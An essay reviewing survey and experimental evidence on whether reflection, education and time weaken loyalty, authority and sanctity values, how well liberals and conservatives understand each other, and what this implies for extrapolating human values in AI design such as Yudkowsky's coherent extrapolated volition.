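Years of college change moral views more than a single course does. *College and the "Culture War"*, by the sociologists Miloš Broćić and Andrew Miles (2021), used surveys that followed young Americans into adulthood and found that higher education made most students' moral concerns more liberal. The effect was strongest in the humanities, arts and social sciences and among graduate students. If anything, students also became more convinced that moral rules are absolute, rather than more relativist.

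The students whose values changed most were studying subjects in which people argue about society and morality, and in which most of their teachers are liberals. If practice in careful reasoning were enough to change people's values, students of mathematics and engineering should have changed at least as much. The students who changed most may have met better arguments, or they may have absorbed the outlook of people they admired. Their growing conviction is consistent with either explanation, and resembles what happened at Princeton, where students who deliberated more grew surer of themselves.

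Deliberative polls remove some of these influences. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens about a policy, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the policy in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil et al., 2010) found that participants in a series of these polls tended to become more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist. Singer would predict the first two changes. The third is a reminder that people can become less attached to nation or rank without becoming individualists.

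Participants in deliberative polls are not students and are not graded, so the polls may be better evidence than the college surveys. But participants are asked to give reasons that strangers can accept, and a farmer who values his parish above the next one may decide not to mention it. Kymlicka feared that public debate about ways of life would favour the articulate, and a weekend of discussion could do the same even with fair briefing papers. The poll questions are also about policies, and a man may vote for more foreign aid after the discussion while still thinking that he owes his brother far more than any foreigner.

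### How much this resembles ideal reflection

Many methods meant to make people more reflective have failed to do so. Deppe and colleagues had people unscramble sentences containing words such as "ponder" and "rational", and had students look at pictures of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* for two minutes. Neither exercise improved scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Telling people to rely on reason, or making them wait ten or twenty seconds before answering, doesn't work well either. Training with feedback, paying people for correct answers and asking them to justify each answer do work. Failing to find an effect on moral judgments is informative only if the method changes how much people reflect. Time pressure reliably makes people worse at problems like those in the test, so it is informative that the experiments that hurried people through the moral questionnaire found no effect.

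A method that works on puzzles may be a poor model of moral reflection. Someone who says that the ball costs ten cents can find her mistake by adding up the prices, but no similar check can show her that she is mistaken about the flag. She can still apply the habit of checking her first answer to moral questions. The Turkish students had just learned that habit when they checked their views on loyalty, and they kept those views.

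Idealized reflection also requires information, consistency and time, and each of these studies supplied only some of them. The training gave people no facts about flags or funerals and did not have them check whether their judgments were consistent. The Princeton course lasted several months and offered information and arguments, but its students were about 20 years old and had limited life experience. They read about duties to strangers and animals but did not spend the term looking after either. Amal, who learned modesty by practising it in a Cairo mosque, would say that they had done only half of the work because they studied duties without practising them. Nobody has run an experiment to test her claim. Such an experiment would follow people through a term of philosophy and a term of religious practice, half of them in the opposite order, and question them again some years later.

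## What the long decline of traditional values does and does not show

Surveys of people's values go back more than forty years and digitized books go back much further, so both cover far more time than any experiment, including the one-term philosophy course at Princeton. People in rich countries have become less religious and less deferential over much of that time. If they changed because they thought harder, this is strong evidence about how reflection affects support for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

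### Security, education and deference

The best-known account of the decline comes from the World Values Survey, which researchers have repeated in dozens of countries since 1981. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey's results from 81 societies to place each one on two scales.

One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to the survey items listed in Vivid Maps, people at the traditional end have strong national pride, want more respect for authority, and would rather teach children obedience and faith than independence and persistence. The scale therefore combines loyalty, authority and sanctity with opinions on abortion. The other scale runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put free choice first.

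Inglehart and Welzel think that countries move along these scales as people's work changes. When people leave farms for factories, they rely less on religious authority. When they leave factories for offices and services, they begin to free themselves from authority in general. People who grow up sure of surviving can give more weight to freedom, and education and wider contacts make them less dependent on their family and neighbours. Traditional societies harshly condemned divorce, homosexuality and abortion because they seemed to threaten child-rearing. In a welfare state people can survive without a strong family, so the rules against these things lose their purpose.

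The theory also predicts that threats to survival will push people back towards authority. In *After Postmaterialism*, Inglehart complained that a critic had overlooked this and treated every move towards traditional values as a refutation.

Age differences support the theory. In rich societies the young are much more secular than the old, but in poor societies without much economic growth young and old hold similar values. People born in the same years also don't become more traditional as they age, so youth alone doesn't explain the gap in rich countries.

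The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) calls the overall trend an "emancipatory moral progression". That is an evaluation, like Kohlberg's description of the later stages in his theory of moral development as higher. The surveys can show how people's values changed, but not whether the change was an improvement.

### Moral words in a century of books

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, measured how often 304 moral words and word stems from Graham and colleagues' dictionary for the five foundations appeared in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They scored each word as a percentage of its own peak so that common words would not outweigh rare ones. In the table, a correlation near 1 means the use of a group of words rose steadily over the century, and one near −1 means it fell steadily.

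| Foundation | Correlation with year | Course of the century |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.06 | Gentle fall to about 1960, steep rise from about 1980 |
| Fairness | 0.24 | Nearly flat, then falling from the late 1970s |
| Loyalty | 0.97 | Steady rise |
| Authority | −0.37 | Fall to about 1950, rise to the late 1960s, then a steep fall |
| Sanctity | −0.88 | Steep fall to about 1980, then a rise |

Of the three binding foundations, only sanctity declined for most of the century. Even that decline may reflect less use of moral language overall, because sanctity words rose and fell almost exactly in step with general moral words such as "good", "evil" and "wrong" (a correlation of 0.98). Both groups of words became more common again after about 1980, which Wheeler and colleagues tentatively connect with the revival of social conservatism under Reagan and Thatcher. A steady growth in reflection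 would not explain that reversal.

Word counts are also a poor measure of what people value, as the Unitarian sermons showed. The peak in authority words in the late 1960s came largely from words like "disobey", "dissent" and "rebel", which an author can use to praise rebellion. The loyalty list includes "group" and "family", which botanists also use, and Google's collection may contain more scientific writing in later decades. The loyalty words that rose after the mid-1960s were ones like "enemy", "immigrant" and "terrorist". The fairness words did not rise and fall together, so their average means little.

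### Countries that have grown apart

Huemer took the spread of liberal values as a sign that people were converging on moral truth. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested whether countries' values are becoming more alike. They used 40 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in every wave from 1981 to 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they calculated how much the national averages varied.

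The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable and grew by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent when they were first surveyed to 18 percent in the latest survey. Among Pakistanis, it rose from 32 to 49 percent.

Wealth alone doesn't explain this. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth may lead some non-Western countries to affirm their own traditions. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries' values have become more alike.

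The divergence was fastest in the earlier waves and has since slowed, and different questions might give another result. The divergence removes a reason for believing that everyone would agree under *ideal* reflection, but it doesn't refute that claim, since neither Australians nor Pakistanis have had full information and unlimited time. Someone who infers from history that thoughtful people end up liberal has to explain why educated people in Hong Kong and Canada have moved at such different speeds, without assuming that the Canadians are further along the same path.

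### Religion since 2020

Between 2010 and 2020, the share of people with any religious affiliation fell by at least five percentage points in 35 countries, according to Pew Research Center (2025). It fell by 17 points in Australia and Chile and by 13 in the United States. Religion News Service (2025) describes a study of more than 100 countries that found religion typically declines in stages across generations. First fewer people attend worship, then fewer consider religion important, and finally fewer identify with a religion.

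Religious decline has paused in the United States. *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith, 2025) found no clear evidence of a revival among young adults, but no further fall either. Baptist News Global reports that 70 percent of American adults identified with a religion in 2025, compared with 71 percent five years earlier. Generations still differ widely, with National Catholic Reporter putting religious identification at 83 percent among people born in 1954 or earlier and 55 percent among those born between 1995 and 2002. It says researchers expect the decline to resume as the older group dies.

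In the Greek results from the World Values Survey's eighth wave (diaNEOsis, *World Values Survey*, 2026), respondents' rating of the importance of God in their lives fell from 8.1 out of 10 in 2017 to 7 in 2025. Greeks also became more accepting of homosexuality. Yet support for a strong leader whom neither parliament nor elections can control nearly doubled, to 17.7 percent, and support for military government more than doubled, to 14.5 percent. Most Greeks still reject both, but a country can evidently become more secular while more of its people support authoritarian rule.

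### Four causes of a decline

Hearing better arguments might lead people to value obedience or reverence less. A man who thinks wives should obey their husbands may change his mind when he can't answer his daughter's objections. This is the cause that most resembles idealized reflection, and the one people usually have in mind when they call the trend moral progress.

People might also correct a factual belief, like those in C. S. Lewis's example who stopped executing witches because they no longer believed in them. A woman who kept Sunday holy because she thought God had commanded it may stop when she loses her faith. A survey will record her as less traditional, although her values may not have changed. Calling her loss of faith a correction assumes that God doesn't exist, which a survey can't establish. People who leave a religion don't always stop believing in God. Deseret News (2025)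 reports that 92 percent of Brazilians without a religion believe in God, compared with 10 percent of Swedes without one.

Wealth and safety can change people's values without any argument, because people stop worrying about the things that made obedience seem urgent. But safety can also give people a reason to change their values. A farmer who demanded obedience from his sons only because the farm would otherwise fail can reasonably demand less of it once he has a pension.

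The remaining cause is generational replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different values take their place. This explains how a national average can fall, but not why the young differ from the old. The young may have heard better arguments, grown up richer, or copied their friends.

### An average that falls while nobody changes their mind

A hypothetical country has five adult age groups of equal size, each spanning twelve years. Everyone has a score from 0 to 100 for how much they value obedience to parents, and keeps it for life. Every twelve years the oldest group dies and a new one reaches adulthood, with the same score as the group just before it.

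| Year | Scores, oldest group to youngest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 | 60 |
| 12 | 70, 60, 50, 40, 40 | 52 |
| 24 | 60, 50, 40, 40, 40 | 46 |
| 36 | 50, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 42 |
| 48 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 |

The average falls by a third over 48 years, but no one alive in year 48 has changed their mind about obedience, because they have all scored 40 since they grew up. Whatever made the young value obedience less happened before the first survey.

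Replacement can also be too slow to notice. Suppose one American adult in 17 dies over five years, and the young adults who replace them are 28 points less likely to be religious, the gap between Pew's oldest and youngest groups. The religious share of the population would fall by less than two points, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between surveys. According to OSV News, Pew found that people of all ages had earlier become less religious as they grew older, but that no age group has changed much recently. The pause may therefore mean that adults have stopped becoming less religious while replacement continues.

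### How often adults change their minds

Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to find out how much real countries resemble the imaginary one. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used American surveys from 2006 to 2014 that interviewed each person three times over four years.

Suppose a woman says in 2006 that children should obey, and in 2008 that they should think for themselves. If she has really changed her mind, her 2008 answer is the better guide to what she will say in 2010. If she has a settled view and merely answered differently on one occasion, the two earlier answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

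third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are. The important number, φ, is 0.5 if people only fluctuate around settled views, and rises towards 1 as more of the changes last.

Of the 183 attitudes and habits examined, 75 showed no sign of lasting change, and for most of the rest φ was below 0.6. For example, one question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were only fluctuations, about 129 of those people should have given the new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. The rate was similarly low for most questions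 and did not exceed 5 percent for any of them.

These figures may understate change. Even if only 1 percent of adults changed every two years, nearly a fifth could change over forty years. The method also misses a shift that moves everyone equally, because the constant absorbs it, and it does not cover changes before age 18. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that most change in American culture comes from younger generations replacing older ones, but that adults do sometimes change.

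Gay rights were the clearest exception. All six questions on the subject showed lasting change, at a time when President Obama and other political leaders were publicly changing their positions. Americans' support for legal marijuana also grew in those years, but mainly through replacement, so similar trends in national polls can have different causes. Even on gay rights, we can't tell how many people had considered the arguments and how many had followed their party.

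Two of the other exceptions concern authority. Some people permanently changed their minds about whether children should obey or think for themselves, and Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may be the reason. Older people were *more* likely than younger ones to make a lasting change on whether ageing parents should live with their adult children, perhaps because they had not had to consider the question before. The method detects that a change lasted but not its direction, so we don't know whether experience made people more dutiful. Still, the finding about ageing parents suggests that someone who reflects on filial duty at 20 may be missing something she would learn at 50.

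If most adults rarely change their minds, the decline of traditional values is mostly evidence about how people form their values when they are young. They could be reflecting then, but adolescents also copy their friends and want to please their teachers, and a survey that starts at 18 can't distinguish these influences from reflection. The stability of older people's values doesn't show that those values would survive reflection either, since many older people may never have examined them.

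### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) that the rapid change in cultural norms is "not mostly driven by reason". He compares cultures to species. When the world contained thousands of small peoples, those that adopted harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear, and others copied the successful ones. Now a few enormous cultures cover most of the world, and peace and wealth protect them from the consequences of bad customs. Their norms change quickly, and little stops harmful changes from lasting. Hanson calls this cultural drift, and his main example of the damage is the low birth rate. He expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, eventually to replace the modern mainstream.

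"Drift" is a misleading name for the change if it has a direction. Rich Western countries have moved in the same direction on divorce, obedience and homosexuality for forty years, and Inglehart and Welzel attribute this to rising security. Hanson could accept this and still be right that people did not reach their new views by reasoning.

It is harder to see why a value's effect on birth rates should count for or against it. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* asks what would be so bad about replacement by the Amish, and points out that many open-minded people descend from insular religious groups. In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a commenter objects that people who dread the loss of their culture are judging by that culture's own values. Few people would call a nun's way of life mistaken because it leaves no descendants. So Hanson's argument gives us reason to doubt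 that liberal values spread through better thinking, but it doesn't show that loyalty, authority or sanctity should have prevailed.

### What would count as evidence of reflection

To show that reflection weakens binding values, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and find that those who heard an argument against these values changed more than similar people who did not. The change would have to last for years. Researchers would also need to check that people's values had changed and not just their factual beliefs, for example by asking someone who has lost her faith whether she would owe God obedience if he existed. And participants would need to hear equally good arguments for loyalty and reverence, since otherwise the study might only show that people move towards whatever view they hear.

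The same result should appear whether people are safe or in danger. Inglehart and Welzel expect people under threat to return to authority, and people in Britain valued loyalty more after the London bombings of 2005. If people abandon loyalty when comfortable and return to it when frightened, there is little reason to treat either view as their considered one. But danger can also give people new reasons to value loyalty, so a woman who values it only as a means will value it more in a war without having changed her mind about whether it matters in itself. Researchers would have to ask her, in wartime and again in peacetime, whether betraying her country would be wrong even if it did no damage.

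The Princeton students did change after hearing arguments, but they were safe, and the course included little about loyalty or sanctity. Mark Boukes's *World Value Survey* project in the Netherlands includes a panel to compare the same people's answers in 2012, 2020 and 2026. That period is long enough to see whether individuals have changed, but researchers would still have to ask them why.

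## Whether conservatives understand liberals better than the reverse

Until someone runs such a study, anyone who predicts what idealized reflection would do to loyalty, authority and sanctity has to rely partly on imagining whether a thoughtful person who holds these values would keep them with more information and time. Many of the writers who expect him to drop them are liberals who give them little weight themselves. If liberals misjudge what it is like to hold these values, their predictions are less reliable.

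### Answering as a typical opponent

The best-known evidence that liberals misjudge conservatives comes from *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012). The study used 2,212 American website visitors (1,174 liberals, 538 moderates and 500 conservatives) whose own moral views the researchers had reported in 2009. Each person filled in four of six short questionnaires taken from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Some asked for the person's own views, and others for the answers a typical liberal or a typical conservative would give. The researchers compared these guesses with liberals' and conservatives' actual answers, both in this sample and in a nationally representative one of 1,001 people.

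Participants of all political views correctly guessed that liberals value care and fairness more, and that conservatives value loyalty, authority and sanctity more, but they all exaggerated the differences. On average they placed the typical liberal and the typical conservative about 1.4 points apart on a six-point scale, when the real gap was about 0.6. Even the most extreme liberals and conservatives were only about one point apart.

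The table gives each group's average error in standard deviations. A positive number means the group overestimated how much the typical liberal or conservative cares about those values.

| Values people estimated | Liberals' error | Moderates' error | Conservatives' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical conservative** | | | |
| Care and fairness | −0.98 | −0.48 | −0.34 |
| Loyalty, authority and sanctity | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
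| **Typical liberal** | | | |
| Care and fairness | 0.40 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Loyalty, authority and sanctity | −0.62 | −0.17 | −0.46 |

Liberals made the largest errors in every comparison, and their largest was underestimating how much conservatives care about suffering and fairness. The two sides' ratings of how relevant suffering is to right and wrong differed by 0.57 points. Conservatives predicted a gap of 0.58 and liberals predicted 1.78.

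Graham and colleagues considered a reason to expect liberals to misunderstand conservatives. A liberal who sees nothing moral in loyalty, authority or sanctity still has to explain why conservatives support policies that seem to hurt people, and she may conclude that they don't mind hurting people.

That mistake could distort a forecast of what reflection would change. Suppose a woman won't move her frail father into a nursing home because he has forbidden it. A liberal who thinks she cares more about obeying him than about his comfort will expect her to change her mind once she thinks properly about his comfort. But she may have been thinking about it for months already, in which case more reflection of that kind would change little.

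Moderates did best on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and conservatives overestimated how much their own side cares about them, so the study doesn't show that people who hold these binding values judge them more accurately. On the relevance of sanctity, conservatives predicted a gap of 1.53 points between the two sides and liberals predicted 1.39, but the real gap was 0.69. Liberals underestimated the loyalty, deference and reverence of other liberals even more than conservatives did. A lack of shared intuitions can't explain that error, because they were judging their own side. It looks more like the result of exaggerated stereotypes. The error also matters for the forecast, since a liberal who thinks that people like her have almost no reverence left will overestimate how completely education and reflection have removed it.

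Graham and colleagues point out that conservatives who visit a psychology website may know more liberals than most conservatives do. Their accuracy about liberals could then come mostly from knowing them rather than from which moral foundations they themselves feel.

### When the question changes

Two other studies found the same asymmetry. *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* describes the 1972 experiment by Robyn Dawes and his co-workers from which Graham and colleagues took their method. Supporters of war (hawks) and opponents (doves) wrote statements for both sides, and each side then judged the statements written for it. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 statements by doves as too extreme, and 11 of the 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 by hawks and 8 of 40 by fellow doves. So doves caricatured hawks slightly more than hawks caricatured doves. In *An Ideological House of Mirrors*,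 Scherer, Windschitl and Graham (2015) asked about psychological motives instead of moral values. Democrats exaggerated the differences between the parties more than Republicans did, and strong partisans exaggerated them more than moderate ones.

On other questions, the asymmetry disappears or reverses. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, asked 2,200 Americans how much they valued things like fair elections. Both parties averaged around 90 out of 100. In the first of two studies, Democrats thought their own side valued these things 32 points more than Republicans did, while Republicans thought their own side was 40 points ahead. In the second, each party thought its own side was ahead by about 40 points.

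Liberals and conservatives also misjudge each other's basic decency about equally. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, asked about acts such as embezzlement and child pornography. According to Scientific American, members of each party thought about 23 percent of their opponents would approve of these acts, but the true figure was under 5 percent for both. Paying people to be accurate didn't remove the error, so they were probably not just using the survey to insult the other side. Participants in research described in *Beyond Trolleyology* predicted how typical liberals and conservatives would answer moral dilemmas. Each side thought its own members would take moral rules more seriously, but the two sides' actual answers showed no reliable difference.

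These results suggest another explanation for the errors of 2012. *Asymmetric polarization* reports several experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which Democrats disliked Republicans more than Republicans disliked Democrats, and links this to a belief that Republicans harm disadvantaged people. Anyone who believes that will give the typical conservative a low score for care, even if they understand loyalty well. On this account, liberals do worst on questions about compassion because they accuse conservatives of lacking it. Similarly, Republicans did worse on questions about fair elections soon after many of them had come to believe that Democrats had stolen an election.

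Education may matter as well. For *The Perception Gap*, Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) surveyed 2,100 Americans the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Both parties thought that about 55 percent of their opponents held extreme views, when about 30 percent did. Democrats with postgraduate degrees were three times as inaccurate as Democrats who had not finished high school, while education made no such difference among Republicans. Educated Democrats were also more likely to say that almost all their friends agreed with them. Democrats and Republicans answered different questions, so the survey can't show which party understands the other better overall, and More in Common, which published it, found the largest errors among the most committed activists on both left and right. But the finding about degrees is a problem for philosophers and AI researchers who forecast what everyone would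 value on reflection, since many of them are highly educated liberals whose friends are too.

Two recent studies looked at how each side expects the other to judge it morally. In *Own or Other Integrity in Expected Moral Judgments?* (2025), Republicans thought Democrats should judge them most harshly for violating care and fairness, and Democrats thought Republicans should judge them most harshly for violating the binding values, so each side knew what the other cared about. *Asymmetric Moral Metaperceptions* found that liberals underestimated how much credit conservatives give them for loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives overestimated how much credit liberals give them for care and fairness. So even if conservatives predict liberals' values well, they don't seem to know how uncaring liberals think they are.

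The same paper offers some evidence that conservatives find it easier to switch moral vocabularies. In tweets about abortion, opponents of abortion emphasized binding values when describing their own position but shifted towards care and fairness when discussing the other side's. Supporters of abortion rights used the language of care and fairness for both.

### Pretending to be an opponent

A questionnaire measures whether someone can guess how much her opponents value something, but not whether she can explain why they value it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a more demanding test in 2011, after Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain the conservative view because they listen. According to *Ideological Turing test*, a person passes if she can present her opponents' view so well that nobody can tell her from someone who really holds it.

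Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols (2024), in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, had 902 Americans write at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans. Half had to pretend to belong to the other party, and could earn a bonus by fooling people. Another 746 Americans then tried to pick out the fakes but did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party. Fake Republicans and fake Democrats were each as convincing as the real ones. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did.

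The test may have been too easy. Readers judged too many statements to be genuine, and 100 words left room for little more than familiar positions. A commenter on the study objected that a proper Turing test lets the judge ask questions. Someone faking a belief might write a good paragraph about reverence but be unable to say whether it is worse to laugh in an empty church or a full one. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) used live debates, but its purpose was to test whether defending the other side reduces hostility.

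*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) tested whether people in Britain could argue convincingly for views they opposed on Brexit, Covid vaccines and veganism. The researchers asked 600 people for three reasons on each side of an issue, and 1,200 others rated how far they agreed with the reasons without knowing who had written them. An opponent's reason passed if supporters of the position agreed with it at least as much as with reasons from their own side. Between 54 and 71 percent passed, depending on the topic, and within each topic neither side did reliably better. People who said they often discussed the issue with opponents did no better either. The researchers removed sarcastic remarks before the rating, so some writers whose reasons passed may have shown more contempt than the raters saw.

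Their results on veganism also show how one side can appear to understand the other better when it doesn't. On a stricter standard, which required real supporters to agree clearly with a reason, non-vegans passed 71 percent of the time and vegans only 32 percent. The gap arose because people who eat meat are lukewarm about their own side's reasons, so hardly anybody could write one that meat eaters would strongly endorse.

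Not everyone passes such tests. For *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) paid Americans to give the most common arguments for and against Obama's health care law. Mastroianni and colleagues report that people imitated the other side poorly. None of these topics closely involves sanctity, and culture-war issues may be harder. Parker, writing in *The Atlantic*, says people judge their opponents' views on taxes or health care fairly well but caricature them on issues such as free speech and immigration. For example, conservatives thought 63 percent of liberals wanted to ban controversial speakers from campuses, but only a third did.

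### Missing evidence or missing prejudice

If some liberals feel no pull from the sacred, one might argue that they cannot judge whether it would survive reflection, or whether it deserves to. On this view, they are like a colour-blind art critic who can learn which paintings other people call garish, and even write a review that could pass for the work of a critic with normal colour vision, but who lacks the evidence on which such judgments rest.

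Another comparison leads to the opposite conclusion. Mastroianni and colleagues describe Ron Stallworth, a black police officer in Colorado Springs who posed over the telephone in 1978 as a would-be white supremacist. He was so convincing that the local Ku Klux Klan wanted him to lead it. Stallworth did not share the Klan's prejudice against black people, and nobody thinks he would have judged the Klan better if he had.

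Stallworth and the colour-blind critic would both pass an imitation test, so we can't tell from a pass which of them a secular liberal resembles. Many liberals may resemble neither, because they have some of these intuitions themselves. Graham and colleagues suggested this when they found that liberals react badly to words like "traitor".

A colour-blind man can check whether other people see a difference that he doesn't. He marks the backs of red and green cards that look identical to him, shuffles them, and asks several people to sort them separately. If they all produce the same piles, they are detecting a real difference. People from one religious tradition might pass a similar test by agreeing about whether an unfamiliar act was sacrilege, as insiders who share a thick concept often can. But Klansmen would also agree about whom to despise, so agreement within a group isn't enough. The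 card test is convincing because strangers from any country sort the cards the same way. Darius's Greeks and Indians would have disagreed about which funerals were proper, but both respected the dead, so this test favours that shared respect over either people's rule about how to show it.

Experiments on individual opponents give a little evidence about whether people are unable to understand each other or merely uninformed. Nautilus' *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (2024) describes a study in which 256 Americans saw a stranger's response to one statement, such as that marriage is holy, and predicted the stranger's other views. They were right just over half the time about strangers who had agreed with them and 39 percent of the time about those who had not, yet were almost as confident about the second group. They could pay for more information, and often did, but still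 misjudged the people they disagreed with, which looks like an inability. However, *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025) found that people improved when told how accurate their guesses about a particular person had been. The improvement didn't carry over to other members of that person's group, but the same was true for people on their own side, so it isn't a sign of a particular inability to understand opponents.

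If the blind-spot argument held for liberals and the sacred, it would also mean that a conservative who feels no pull towards equality couldn't dismiss equality as a value, and that nobody could reject the code of a blood feud without having wanted to kill for the family's honour. Lacking an intuition can't by itself disqualify a critic, though it does give her a reason to ask people who have had it.

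### Witnesses who have held both outlooks

John Stuart Mill thought we should judge which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. We can compare moral outlooks in a similar way, by asking people who have held both, but the answers we should expect depend on whether giving up an outlook is more like losing colour vision or getting over a prejudice. A woman who loses her colour vision after an injury will say that ripe tomatoes still differ from unripe ones in a way she can no longer see. A man who thought a neighbouring people were all thieves, and lost his contempt for them after working with some, will usually say that his contempt never showed him anything real.

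An interviewer could ask a former believer whether she has stopped perceiving something real or stopped imagining it, and what mistake she found. If she says only that she misses the hymns, she may have lost comfort or company. It would be better to ask her whether laughing at a funeral is wrong only because it upsets the mourners. If she thinks it would be wrong even with no mourners there, she has kept some of her sense of the sacred without the theology.

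Such witnesses need checking. Converts in either direction want to believe they chose well and may remember their old outlook badly, and people whose reverence was always weak probably leave most easily. An imitation test would be useful, particularly one with questions. A former believer could describe prayer as a believer would, and a woman like Amal, who grew up in a family that wasn't devout, could explain why a secular friend sees no need for a veil. People who currently hold each view would judge the answers, and anyone who failed would be a poor witness to the outlook she had left.

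Testimony from people who passed would be most informative if those who had changed in opposite directions agreed, for instance if former believers and new ones both said they had learned something from reverence. If each group instead thought its own change was the improvement, a forecaster would have no grounds for trusting only the people who had moved toward her own view.

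## Extrapolating values for AI: all humanity or each community

People who changed their outlook in opposite directions may each think they improved. A forecaster can then suspend judgment, but someone building an AI to act on people's extrapolated values has to decide whose values to start from. Those people are the base of the extrapolation. The base could be all of humanity, or each community could have its own.

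The choice matters most for loyalty, authority and sanctity. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, so that wish will be strong whether the AI extrapolates from all humanity or from one community. But almost everyone in a town might want the whole town to rest on the Sabbath, even if almost nobody elsewhere shares that wish.

### The militants and the atheist

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the values of all humanity. He argues for this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who fear that their superintelligence might ruin a future in which Islam spreads across the galaxies. One suggests working out what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, and then following it themselves. Another would tell the American to study the Qur'an and do what it says, but a colleague points out that he would never listen. They need advice that can correct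 errors a person doesn't know he is making. The best way to persuade the American to accept it is to show that he would want the al-Qaeda programmers to follow it too.

Yudkowsky puts himself in the atheist's place and thinks the militants would tell him to act on what he would want if he knew more and thought better. They can't expect him to extrapolate only Muslims' values, so they would ask him to include everyone's. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to see that Islam is true. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice but expect a different result. He also hopes that including all of humanity would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

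Each side accepts this plan partly because it expects to be proved right. Yudkowsky knows this, and says he would not want the militants to discover in advance that everyone ends up an atheist, because they might interfere. But his account of volition makes the militants' consent look weak. If extrapolation leads to atheism, a militant who asks for it only because he thinks it leads to Islam is like Fred asking for the wrong box.

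Yudkowsky could reply that the atheist takes the same risk, just as two people can fairly agree to toss a coin even though each hopes to win. The shared risk gives both sides a good reason not to fight, but winning a toss doesn't show that the winner was right. Similarly, if the militants lost their faith under extrapolation, their earlier agreement to the procedure would not show that their faith had been a mistake.

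The thought experiment also doesn't single out all humanity as the group whose values should be extrapolated. The militants could instead ask the atheist to extrapolate each community's values separately and let each live by its own result, and he could ask the same of them. Both sides could follow that advice without expecting to convert the other.

### Why Yudkowsky starts with everyone

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for not starting with a separate wish for each person is that people could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back. Once everyone had a separate wish, nobody could change the rules about how those wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

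Yudkowsky also worries about babies. He writes that the push toward adulthood comes only from a baby's genes and parents, not from anything in the mind of a six-month-old. If an AI extrapolated the baby's wishes alone, it might produce a kind of super-infant, so he wants other people's wishes for the baby to count as well.

These arguments work better against extrapolating each individual's values separately than against doing so for each community. A community contains adults who want its babies to grow up. Two communities could also agree to merge later, as states sometimes do. If all humanity's values were extrapolated together, a small community might find it harder, or even impossible, to separate, since it would need enough support from everyone else.

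Yudkowsky also recognizes that if 80 percent of humanity turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent from the process, or to make them grow up selfish too. He won't write a rule against this into the design, for the same reason he leaves out a bill of rights. He would let the programmers refuse to run the system, but not adjust it until they liked the result.

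### The case against assuming convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, object to looking for values that everyone would share. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. They think much work on AI safety, including CEV, rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got different but consistent geometries, and they think people can likewise work on AI safety without assuming convergence.

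They say that some disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think, and cite Graham and colleagues' 2009 comparison of liberals and conservatives as part of the evidence. But participants in that study received no extra information or time to think. The experiment by Isern-Mas and colleagues is better evidence because people disagreed about bioethics as much after thinking as before, though they received no new facts.

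A defender of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can reply that the design doesn't depend on convergence, because the system acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. One defender gave this reply to the conservative researchers.

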